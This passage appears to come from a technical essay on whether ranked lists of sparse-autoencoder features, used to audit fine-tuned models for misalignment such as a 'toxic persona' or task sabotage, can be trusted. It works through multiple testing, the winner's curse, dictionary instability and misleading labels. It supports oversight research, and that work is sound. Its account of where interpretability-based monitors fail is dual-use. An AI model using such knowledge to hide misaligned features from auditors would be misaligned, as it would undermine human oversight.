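At most 64 of OpenAI's features are active on any token. If 44 prompts had 100 tokens each (an invented length), at most 281,600 features could fire even once in each model. More than 1.5 million features would then show a change of exactly zero and could not pass any test. An estimate of 105,000 false passes is therefore far too high for a small set of texts.

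Many of the features that do fire are inactive on most texts and occasionally fire strongly, so one unusual text can account for nearly all of a feature's measured change. The changes therefore have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values turn up more often than the bell curve predicts.

Related features also tend to rise and fall together. This doesn't change the expected number of false passes, but it makes the actual number much less predictable, because one odd batch of texts can raise the scores of hundreds of features at once. It also means that ten top-ranked features may be only two or three findings. Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which professionals wrote emails with or without access to ChatGPT, and found that three separate features tracked the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

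A permutation test needs no formula for any of this. Both models have read the same texts, so researchers have a before value and an after value for every feature on every text. They toss a coin for each text and, if it lands heads, swap the two values for every feature. Then they recompute every change and record the largest. After a few thousand rounds, they know how large the top change gets when the labels "before" and "after" mean nothing. They report a change measured with the true labels only if it exceeds, say, 95% of those maxima. Swapping all of a text's values together preserves the sparsity, the heavy tails and the correlations between features.

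Even a permutation test doesn't show whether a rise is large enough to matter. Training alters a model's weights, so almost every active feature changes at least a little, and with enough texts nearly any consistent change would pass the test, however tiny. Passing only makes it unlikely that the rise is an accident of the texts.

### The winner's curse

The sampling error that helped a feature reach the top will be different on new texts, so top-ranked features usually show a smaller rise the next time someone measures them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose that the true changes across the dictionary are spread around zero with standard deviation τ, that measurement adds an error with standard deviation σ, and that both follow the bell curve. The best estimate of the true change behind a measured change Δ is then

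estimate = Δ · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, the factor is 0.0001 / 0.0005, or one fifth. The measured changes have a standard deviation of √0.0005, about 0.022, so the largest of 2.1 million will lie near 5 × 0.022 = 0.11. The best estimate of its true change is one fifth of that, or 0.022. A report that printed 0.11 would overstate the rise fivefold, and a second team would get a much smaller figure even if neither team had made a mistake. With four times as many independent texts, σ would halve and the factor would rise to one half. The formula shrinks every change by the same factor, so it shrinks the large changes too much if most features don't change at all and a few change enormously.

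Ordinary error bars don't account for picking the largest of many measurements. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated many measurements whose true values did not differ and put the usual 90% interval around the largest. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. When the true values differed by a medium amount, it contained the true value 78% of the time.

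The cause is double dipping, which means using the same data both to choose a question and to answer it. OpenAI's ten features went through three rounds of selection on the same 44 prompts, so their published steering scores are probably slightly inflated. The inflation is unlikely to be large, because subtracting the same directions also suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, an effect the three rounds had not selected for.

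### How many observations there really are

All these calculations need a standard error, and a standard error depends on how many independent observations there are. Tokens from one prompt aren't independent. If a prompt is a sarcastic review, a sarcasm feature may fire on a hundred of its tokens, but the researchers have still seen only one sarcastic review. A standard correction is

effective number = total tokens / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

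where m is the number of tokens per text and ρ is the correlation between two tokens of the same text. With 44 prompts of 100 tokens and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so 4,400 tokens are worth about 212 independent ones. An analyst who treated every token as independent would get a standard error 4.6 times too small, and a feature that seemed to have risen by 5 standard errors would really have risen by 1.1. The problem is worst for features that stay active over long passages, and Wang and colleagues observe that many of their ten misalignment features are of this kind.

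Researchers can avoid the problem by computing one value per text. Carlson records only whether a feature fired anywhere in the text, partly because nobody understands well what the strength of an activation means. But if the texts are a model's own answers and training made them longer, most features would have more chances to fire, and many would appear to rise. An average per text is less sensitive to length. Neither method helps if fifty prompts are variations on one template, since they resemble each other much as tokens of one text do.

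More texts also can't make up for having only one training run. They reduce the error in the measured difference between two snapshots, but they don't show what would happen if the company trained the model again with the data in a different order. Comparing two snapshots from one run can be enough when a company only wants to know how the model it is about to release differs from an earlier snapshot. To claim that a certain kind of training makes a feature more active, researchers need several runs. OpenAI's average over nine misaligned models is a good start. But when Wang and colleagues found "sarcasm in fiction" more active after obviously wrong advice than after subtly wrong advice, they had only one run per dataset, though they had several datasets of each kind.

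### Choosing the score to sort by

How researchers measure change also affects which features reach the top. In the earlier example, one feature rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and another from 0.01 to 0.05. The table adds a third feature and the standardised change, which is the raw change divided by its standard error. We assume 100 texts with one value per text.

| Feature | Mean before | Mean after | Raw change | Standardised change |
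|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fires strongly on most texts | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B: rises a little on many texts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 |
| C: fires on one text, only after training | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

Sorting by raw change puts C first, although its whole score comes from a single text. It also puts A ahead of B, because A's values are so large that their ordinary variation exceeds B's entire rise. This is probably one reason why formatting features, which tend to fire often, rank so high in published lists. Sorting by standardised change puts B first. Carlson standardises because features that fire often vary more and would otherwise dominate the list.

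Standardising can hide important features that fire on few texts. A feature that was silent before training and fires equally strongly on k texts afterwards gets a standardised change of about √k, as long as k is a small share of the texts. In a set of 100, it would have to fire on about 20 to reach a standardised change of 5. If C's single text is the one in which the model sabotages its task, an auditor needs to see C more than any other feature, but standardising would rank it low. Researchers could publish both rankings, or sort by raw change after removing the features that fail a permutation test.

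Neither score is designed to find the features that control behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared several ways of picking features on four pairs of model and SAE. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and intervened on them in 1,755 others. Ablating the features picked by attribution changed the model's output more, on average, than ablating those picked by correlation, rank tests or the coefficients of a linear probe (a simple predictor fitted to the activations). These scores measure how activations vary with the output across prompts, not how they change with training, so the result is only indirect evidence about model diffing.

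In one example from Guo and colleagues, a lower-ranked feature had a larger effect than the top-ranked one. Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues say they chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates their point but adds little evidence for it.

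### Counting the analyst's choices

The calculations so far have assumed one ranking, but a real project produces many. Suppose researchers have six sets of texts, record activations at three layers, and compare four before-and-after pairs of snapshots. They rank the rising and falling features separately. That makes 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 rankings. They could publish the top 10, 50 or 100 features from any of these, which gives 432 possible lists.

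Suppose also that one feature in 200 has a label that would alarm a safety researcher, such as "hiding evidence", and that these features are no more likely than others to reach the top. A top-ten list then contains at least one alarming label with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, so on average about seven of the 144 top-ten lists would contain one. A list of 100 features would contain one 39% of the time. A team that writes up only its most striking list can therefore mislead readers even if it describes that list accurately.

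*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a pipeline with several choices of this kind. For each subject area, the researchers kept the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. They then selected among these by hand, using written explanations and giving priority to features that appeared in the rankings of several areas. They also trained a comparison model on harmless data from the same area, to cancel out features that move with any training on that subject. The comparison model and the preference for recurring features are sensible precautions. The selection by hand is harder to correct for, because a permutation test would have to repeat it in every round, with people reading explanations of features that chance had put at the top.

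### What the statistical remedies can repair

Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. Researchers divide the texts at random into two parts, rank the features on one part and measure the top ones on the other. Suppose the error σ is again 0.02 on each part. The feature that rose by 0.11 on the texts used for ranking would rise by about 0.022 on the others, barely more than one standard error, and the researchers would learn that they had found very little. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the method works even when the selection was informal. Researchers can browse, read labels and follow hunches, provided that nobody looks at the second part before the choice is final. The drawback is that they have fewer texts for each step. Texts written from the same template also have to go into the same part, and splitting the texts cannot show whether a result would hold in a second training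 run.

The Bonferroni correction uses all the texts together and sets a stricter threshold. It divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature needs a p-value below 0.05 / 2,100,000, or about 0.000000024. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed.) On the bell curve, this is a z of about 5.5, slightly above the largest z that noise usually produces in that many tests. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, however the features are correlated.

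Such a strict threshold excludes almost all rare features. In the coin-toss test, a feature whose value differs between the models on only k texts can't have a p-value below 1 in 2ᵏ, the chance that all k coins land heads. To pass the Bonferroni threshold, a feature would have to rise on at least 26 texts, so in a set of 44 prompts, one tied to a handful of scenarios could never pass. Rare features can pass more easily if each change is compared with the largest one in every round, where five texts can be enough if the change is large.

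Carlson shows how much the choice of rule matters. In one experiment he reanalysed, people explained why prices were rising, some after reading an expert's explanation. With 758 responses and 5,420 features, Bonferroni gave 97 findings. A resampling method that takes the correlations into account gave 106. Accepting a 5% chance of five or more false findings, instead of a 5% chance of any, gave 162. In another experiment, some participants read a news article about inflation and others read one about tourist attractions in Miami. The strict rules left three findings, including one of no interest, a feature for the word "a" or "an" before "result".

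Bonferroni correction also doesn't fully remove the winner's curse. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true value of 4, all the others had a true value of 0, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, below a target q. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most q · k / N, where N is the number of tests. They then report the first k features. To report 1,000 out of 2.1 million features at a target of 10%, the 1,000th p-value must be at most 0.1 × 1,000 / 2,100,000, or about 0.000048. If nothing had changed,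 about 100 features would have p-values that small, so roughly 90% of the 1,000 reported features should be real.

This guarantee depends on the tests being independent or related only in certain ways, which Carlson considers implausible for SAE features. It also applies only to the complete list. If someone reads the labels of all 1,000 features and publishes the ten most alarming, all ten could be false, and that person could still truthfully report a false discovery rate of 10%.

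Inference conditional on selection corrects the top feature's interval to account for its having ranked first. It treats the feature's score as drawn only from the part of the bell curve above the runner-up's score. If the errors are independent and the top two scores are 9 and 5, the lower 95% limit for the top feature's true score is about 7.35 with or without the correction. If the scores are 5.0 and 4.9, the corrected limit drops to about −25. That limit is too low to be useful, but it is fair because a slightly different sample would have put another feature first. The method needs a selection rule that can be stated exactly, so it doesn't suit a list that staff have filtered by judgement.

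### Knockoffs, and a test of them on SAE features

Model-X knockoffs control the false discovery rate by giving each feature a decoy. The decoys, called knockoffs, imitate the real features' correlations with one another but add no information about the outcome. Researchers fit one predictive model to features and decoys together, and score each feature by

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

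For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are flukes. For a target of at most 10% flukes among the selected features, researchers take the lowest threshold t at which the number of scores at or below −t, plus one, is no more than a tenth of the number at or above t.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. From the SAE's 32,768 features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158. By the rule above, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower. Among the top three features, the most frequent fired on 74% of the inputs and the least frequent on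 5%, so a feature can be informative without being frequent.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these active features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlation. The experiment does not support the second claim. The procedure limits how many uninformative features are selected, but not how many informative ones are missed, and the kind of regression he used often gives a weight near zero to a feature that duplicates another, however informative it is. He also treats the features with the most negative scores as actively misleading, although irrelevant features should produce some negative scores.

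The 10% guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because he generated the decoys from a bell-curve approximation of the SAE activations, which are never negative and are often exactly zero. The experiment covers one layer and one random seed, and the only accuracy he gives for the classifier, 77.4%, was measured on the sentences it was trained on. He acknowledges that filtering by average activation may have removed rare but important features, and that the method finds associations, not causes. The study usefully demonstrates that the method can run on SAE features. But he tested features against the sentiment of reviews, not against a change in training, so his figure of 25% does not measure how many of the features in a before-and-after list are real.

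### When chance is no longer a good explanation

Defenders of ranked lists can fairly reply that the strongest published results are too large and too regular to be flukes. Selection distorts results most when the signal is weak. In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, an ordinary 90% interval almost never contained the winner's true value. But when the real differences were strong, it did so 89% of the time, because the same candidate won nearly every time. A feature that rises by 30 standard errors, measured over independent texts, doesn't need a delicate correction for selection.

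A feature's recurrence across lists is even better evidence. By chance, two independent lists of 1,000 features out of 2.1 million would share about half a feature on average, and three such lists would have a feature in common only about once in 4,400 attempts. Real lists are less independent because they often use the same texts and the same dictionary. Features that fire often can also reach the top of every list sorted by raw change, as the feature for the colon in JSON did in three of Anthropic's four lists. The fair comparison is with lists from models that had harmless training of the same kind.

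OpenAI's results do well by this standard. Wang and colleagues report that, for the features that steer misalignment most, the average activation on any one of the 44 prompts accurately separated misaligned models from aligned ones, including some they had fine-tuned on correct advice. Prompts unrelated to misalignment separated the models less well. Wang and colleagues were again testing models they were already studying, but a handful of odd prompts can't have produced the result.

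For a feature like the toxic persona, the main doubt is therefore what it represents and whether it causes the misbehaviour, rather than whether its rise was due to chance. Its activation could rise in every model because it causes the misbehaviour, or because the training sets share some other property that it responds to. GPT-4o wrote all the questions and answers in the eight sets of bad advice by the same procedure, so those sets have an obvious property in common. Wang and colleagues think this explains why the eight sets caused similar amounts of misalignment. The insecure code came from a different procedure, and the model trained on it had the most distinctive pattern of active features.

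## How far the top of the list depends on the dictionary

A permutation test can show that a feature really became more active, and a second batch of texts can show by how much. But both checks use a single dictionary. Another dictionary trained on the same activations might contain nothing like the first one's top feature, and its own top features could suggest a different account of what the training did.

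### What one dictionary offers

A ranking can include only features that the dictionary contains. Suppose a dictionary has two features in a two-dimensional space, "apology" along (1, 0) and "legal language" along (0, 1). Training gives the model a new concept along (0.6, 0.8). When that concept is present at strength 5 on some token, the activation is (3, 4), which the SAE reconstructs perfectly by firing "apology" at 3 and "legal language" at 4. A reader of the ranking would conclude that the model had become more apologetic and more legalistic, and the error term would be zero, so it wouldn't reveal the new concept either.

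The top of the list also depends on the dictionary's size. Barez and colleagues explain that a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If a rise of 0.12 splits evenly among four narrow features, each rises by 0.03, and all four may miss a top-ten list that the broad feature would have topped.

To measure how much a dictionary misses, researchers need activations whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated such data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 were active at a time, some far more often than others. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with the correct number of total and active features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered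 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Unlike real features, the synthetic ones were independent of one another, so these percentages don't carry over to a language model. The bias towards frequent features is still a concern for auditors, who often look for a feature tied to rare misconduct.

### Training the same dictionary twice

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an experiment in which Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from Llama-3-8B with different seeds. Only about 30% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot.

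A feature without a counterpart in another dictionary may still be meaningful. One dictionary might have features for sarcasm in reviews and sarcasm in fiction, while another has features for sarcastic praise and sarcastic advice, and all four could be accurate. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the spaces spanned by groups of features largely recur even when the individual features do not. That fits the partial replication of OpenAI's results, in which sarcasm and villainy recurred in other models with other dictionaries. A finding about a theme is therefore more likely to hold with another dictionary than a finding about one numbered feature.

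In seven of the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, the features ranked highest by ablation were less stable than the rest, even though the model presumably relies on them.

They trained SAEs on open models ranging from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, usually with five seeds per model. Each SAE was trained on the middle layer, using text from Wikipedia. It had four times as many features as the layer has dimensions and kept at most 64 active on a token. They ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's next-token predictions. A feature counted as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in another run's dictionary. This threshold is fairly lenient, since 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, but it is far above chance. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

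On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

### One direction, many ways to rebuild it

Delisle and Tan trace this result to massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values attract the model's attention to those tokens and can be mostly independent of what the text says. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have activations this large, but because variance depends on squared distances, they put about 97% of the variance along a single direction.

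An SAE can rebuild a single direction in many ways. Let the dominant direction be (1, 0) and the activation (12, 0). One training run might learn a feature along (1, 0) and fire it at 12. Another might learn two features, along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and fire both at 10:

10 · (0.6, 0.8) + 10 · (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0)

Both solutions are exact and stay well within the limit of 64 active features, so training doesn't favour either. Yet the cosine between (1, 0) and each of the other two directions is 0.6, so by the 0.7 threshold the two runs share no features. With a third dimension, a run could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead, whose cosine with the first pair is only 0.36. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a vast number of such pairs are possible.

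The example also shows why these features look important. In the two-feature solution, the parts along the second dimension, 8 and −8, cancel each other. Ablating one feature leaves (6, 8), which is wrong by 6 along the dominant direction and by 8 along a direction where the model's activation was zero. The error grows as the features tilt further from the dominant direction. With directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each feature must fire at about 21.4. Ablating one then causes a squared error of about 459, while ablating both causes only 144. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the damage. These features therefore ranked high mainly because ablating them upset a cancellation within the SAE's own reconstruction.

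A penalty on firing strength should favour the single feature, because its strength is 12 and the pair's strengths total 20. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a counterpart rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error hardly changed.

In their main repair, they subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder under the same sparsity rule, and add the direction back before the activations return to the model. In the models where the top features had been unstable, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The table gives results for six models, and its sharing columns show the percentage of features with a counterpart in another run.

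| Model | Variance along dominant direction (%) | Sharing, whole dictionary | Sharing, top 50 by ablation | Sharing, top 50 by gradient attribution | Sharing, top 50 by ablation after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 94.5 |
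| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 45.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 16.0 | 94.5 |

The two Gemma models have the least dominant main direction, and their top features were more stable than the dictionary as a whole when ranked by ablation, but not when ranked by gradient attribution. This may matter for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic picked its features by gradient attribution, although nobody has shown that its dictionary has the same problem.

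Delisle and Tan got similar results from existing dictionaries, without retraining, by removing features that lean noticeably towards the dominant direction from the ranking. These made up between 0.7% and 3.9% of the total. They then tested whether editing five features chosen from the top 50 could make a model switch between "is" and "are", without disturbing its choice when only an irrelevant noun had changed. With the original list, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, and five features from a random set did no better. With the corrected list, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 65% of cases with either list.

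The instability also depends on how researchers ablate features. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's value with another of its usual nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features were shared without any repair, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's were. The repair fixes only the top of the ranking, and between 32% and 56% of features across the whole dictionary still had no counterpart.

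### From ablation damage to activation change

Delisle and Tan ranked features by ablation damage within one model rather than by activation change, so their figures apply to before-and-after lists only by analogy.

A feature that helps to rebuild a massive activation could rank high because of a small proportional change. Suppose each text has 100 tokens and the feature fires at 400 on the first token of each. If training makes the massive activation 2% larger, the feature fires at 408 instead, and its mean rises by 0.08. Another feature, for hiding evidence, fires at 5 on one more token per text than before, so its mean rises by only 0.05 and it ranks lower. Standardising the changes might not help, because a massive activation is much the same in every text and its rise would look very consistent.

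Leaving the first token out of the averages is an easy precaution, but it doesn't always work. It cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from about 97% to 4% or less in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, though the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The dictionaries behind the published safety analyses may well be less affected. Templeton and colleagues penalised firing strength when training theirs for Claude 3 Sonnet, much like the training objective that Delisle and Tan found to be safe. With that objective, 95–100% of the top 50 features were shared in all eight models where Delisle and Tan tried it. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o instead limits the number of active features to 64, which is the more vulnerable design. However, OpenAI rescaled each token's activations to a common size in its earlier GPT-2 dictionaries, which greatly reduces the weight of massive activations. The toxic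 persona feature is also unlikely to be this artefact, since it responds to recognisable content.

### Artefacts of comparing two models

Applying one dictionary to two snapshots creates another problem, because training can change how a model stores a concept without changing how much the model uses it. In an invented example, the concept "refund" lies along (1, 0) before training, and the dictionary has a feature there. Training rotates the concept by 30 degrees, to about (0.87, 0.5). On a token where the concept has strength 10 both before and after training, the activation moves from (10, 0) to about (8.7, 5). The "refund" feature falls by 1.3, while the feature along (0, 1), perhaps "complaint", rises from 0 to 5 and goes to the top of the list.

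Reconstruction error would not reveal the rotation, because the two features rebuild the rotated vector perfectly, but the number of active features would, since it rises from one to two. Anthropic's check for Sonnet 4.5 covered both error and sparsity, so in principle it could catch such a rotation. But the check relies on averages over many features, which would barely change if only a few important directions were rotated.

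Massive activations can weaken the check further. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If such a dictionary missed 66% of that remaining variance on a later snapshot, the overall score would drop only to 99.93%. To check whether a dictionary fits both models, researchers need to measure the error outside the dominant direction separately.

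A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, to avoid borrowing a dictionary from one of them. Each feature has a single firing strength but two directions, d_A for the model before training and d_B for the model after. If d_B is long and d_A is close to zero, the feature looks like something that training added. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025) warned that a feature can look exclusive to one model when it isn't.

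The penalty used to train the dictionary can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have the concept. One common version multiplies each feature's strength by (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖), the summed lengths of its directions in models A and B. Suppose a concept fires at strength 1, and its direction has length 1 in A and 0.2 in B. If the dictionary gives it length s in B, the squared error there is (0.2 − s)² and the added penalty is λs. With λ at 0.4, their sum is smallest at s = 0, so the feature looks exclusive to A. A joint penalty, √(‖d_A‖² + ‖d_B‖²), would shorten both directions by the same proportion and preserve their ratio.

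The first penalty is also no higher when the dictionary stores one shared concept twice. A feature with length 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty per unit of strength, and so does a pair of features that each belong to one model. Researchers could then report that training removed one concept and added another even though nothing had changed. Under the joint penalty, the shared feature adds only about 1.41 while the pair still adds 2, so dictionary training favours the shared feature.

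Delisle and Tan ran both versions on Pythia-1.4B, comparing a snapshot from partway through its training with the final model. With the first penalty at its weakest setting, 13.4% of features seemed exclusive to the earlier snapshot. That share fell to 0.15% at three times the setting and 0.10% at ten times. The joint penalty produced no exclusive features at any setting, nor did a crosscoder that limits how many features are active. These counts come from one seed, and none is known to be correct. A rule that favours sharing could merge concepts that differ. But when the number of "new" features depends this heavily on a setting the analyst chose, readers can learn very little about the training from that number alone.

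The top-ranked features are also unstable in crosscoders. For the same two snapshots, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Only 2.7% of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run, compared with almost 70% of all features. Removing the dominant direction from both models raised the top-50 share to 93%. This is their closest experiment to model diffing, but they didn't rank features by how much each one changed.

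### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A dictionary that finds what a model has learned should do worse on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs from ordinary Pythia models with SAEs from versions with random weights. They sampled 100 features per SAE and had a language model write a label for each. The language model then used the label to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in new examples.

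In the larger models, labels for features of random networks scored about as well as labels for features of trained ones. The scores were close to chance only in a control that Heap and colleagues ran by replacing a trained model's input with fresh noise for every token.

A random network still turns the word "dog" into similar activations each time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "dog", and the label "the word dog" describes that feature well. The control removes this regularity by giving "dog" a different input each time it occurs.

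Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The result therefore shows that a good label score is weak evidence of learned computation, but not that the features of trained models only detect particular words.

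Earlier results were also more favorable to the scores. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that label scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because even its raw input consists of rare items that carry meaning by themselves.

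Features that only detect a particular word affect a before-and-after ranking most when the averages include the model's own answers, as they did on three of Anthropic's tests for Sonnet 4.5. A feature that only fires on the word "suspicious" could then rise in the ranking and pass every automatic check of its label, although researchers could have learned as much by counting words.

### Dictionaries with random parts

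Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and compared ordinary ones with three kinds whose training was restricted. The first had a frozen decoder, so every feature's direction stayed at its random starting value while the encoder learned when the feature should fire. The second had a frozen encoder, so training could change directions and firing thresholds but not the weights that determine what each feature responds to. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

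The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. In another, their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They also matched or beat ordinary SAEs at editing facts. For example, an edit might aim to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

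These results are less damaging than they first appear, because a direction can learn a lot and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value. For example, a direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can move to 0.8 times its starting value plus 0.6 times the useful direction. Its cosine with the useful direction is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in that layer. Shi and colleagues understate how far such directions can move when they describe them as barely moving from their random initialisation.

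The fully frozen SAEs are a stricter test, and ordinary SAEs clearly outperform them on several measures. Freezing the decoder or encoder reduced explained variance from 85% to about 60%. Scores for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.63. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

One test failed to distinguish even ordinary SAEs from SAEs with a frozen decoder. Researchers pick the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and measure how well that feature classifies new texts. In one comparison, Korznikov and colleagues found an accuracy of 0.70 for both kinds of SAE. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by luck. A close match between one selected feature and one concept is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary has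 found a unit the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. The results also don't rule out the weakest claim about a ranked list, that a feature's rise reflects a real change in the model. If training shifts a model's activations, even a feature with a random direction can rise because of that shift, and the rise can recur on new texts. But this doesn't show that the model uses the feature as a unit. To test that stronger claim, researchers could repeat the ranking with a partly random dictionary. If its top ten features had equally striking labels, the labels in the original list would be no evidence that the SAE had found the model's own concepts.

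## Reading meaning into a single feature

Even if a feature's rise is real and other dictionaries contain much the same feature, the ranking shows only that, say, feature 48,211 fires more than it used to. Everything else readers take from the list comes from the feature's label.

### How a label is made and scored

Labeling a whole dictionary of features is now cheap. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a million labels would cost about $200. They ran models over 10 million tokens of web text and collected 32-token snippets on which each feature fired. They then showed a language model 40 of these snippets per feature, with the firing tokens marked, and asked it for a short description. To test a label, they used a task called detection, in which a language model is given the label and a mixture of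 new snippets and has to pick the ones that make the feature fire. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

Most pipelines show the labeler only the snippets on which the feature fires most strongly, and these are a small and unusual share of the text on which it fires. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note that weak firings typically far outnumber strong ones. They also point out that the token on which a feature fires may not be the one that triggered it, because a model carries information forward from earlier in the text. A labeler who looks only at the tokens where the feature fires can therefore miss the trigger.

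The research group EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, a rule that predicts which texts will make the feature fire. In its example, a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every firing, but low precision because it also predicts many that don't happen. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. Its predictions are correct, so its precision is high, but its recall is low because it misses the firings after "won't".

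An invented feature shows how badly a label can do while fitting nearly all the strongest firings. The feature fires on 10,000 passages in a large collection. Of the 100 strongest firings, 95 are on passages about forged documents, so the labeler writes "forged documents". But only 2,000 of the 10,000 firings are on such passages. The other 8,000 are weak firings on ordinary paperwork, such as invoices and signed forms. The collection contains 2,500 passages about forgery in all, which gives

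recall = 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

precision = 2,000 / 2,500 = 80%

The label fits 95% of the examples that the labeler saw and a fifth of the feature's firings.

Weighting firings by strength can make a label fair for one collection of texts but not for another. If the feature fires at an average strength of 4 on forgery and 0.5 on paperwork, forgery accounts for 8,000 of the 12,000 units of total activation, or two thirds, and the label is a fair summary of the feature on that collection. But a before-and-after ranking usually uses different texts. Suppose auditors test a model on office tasks that involve no forgery, and training raises the share of tokens on which the feature fires weakly from 10% to 30%. Its mean activation rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which may be enough to put it near the top of the list. The feature would then be listed as "forged documents", although every firing was on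 something like an invoice.

### Neuron 221

Researchers at Google found a version of this problem before sparse autoencoders came into use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran several collections of sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in its last layer.

The top sentences for neuron 221 among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label that the other two contradicted.

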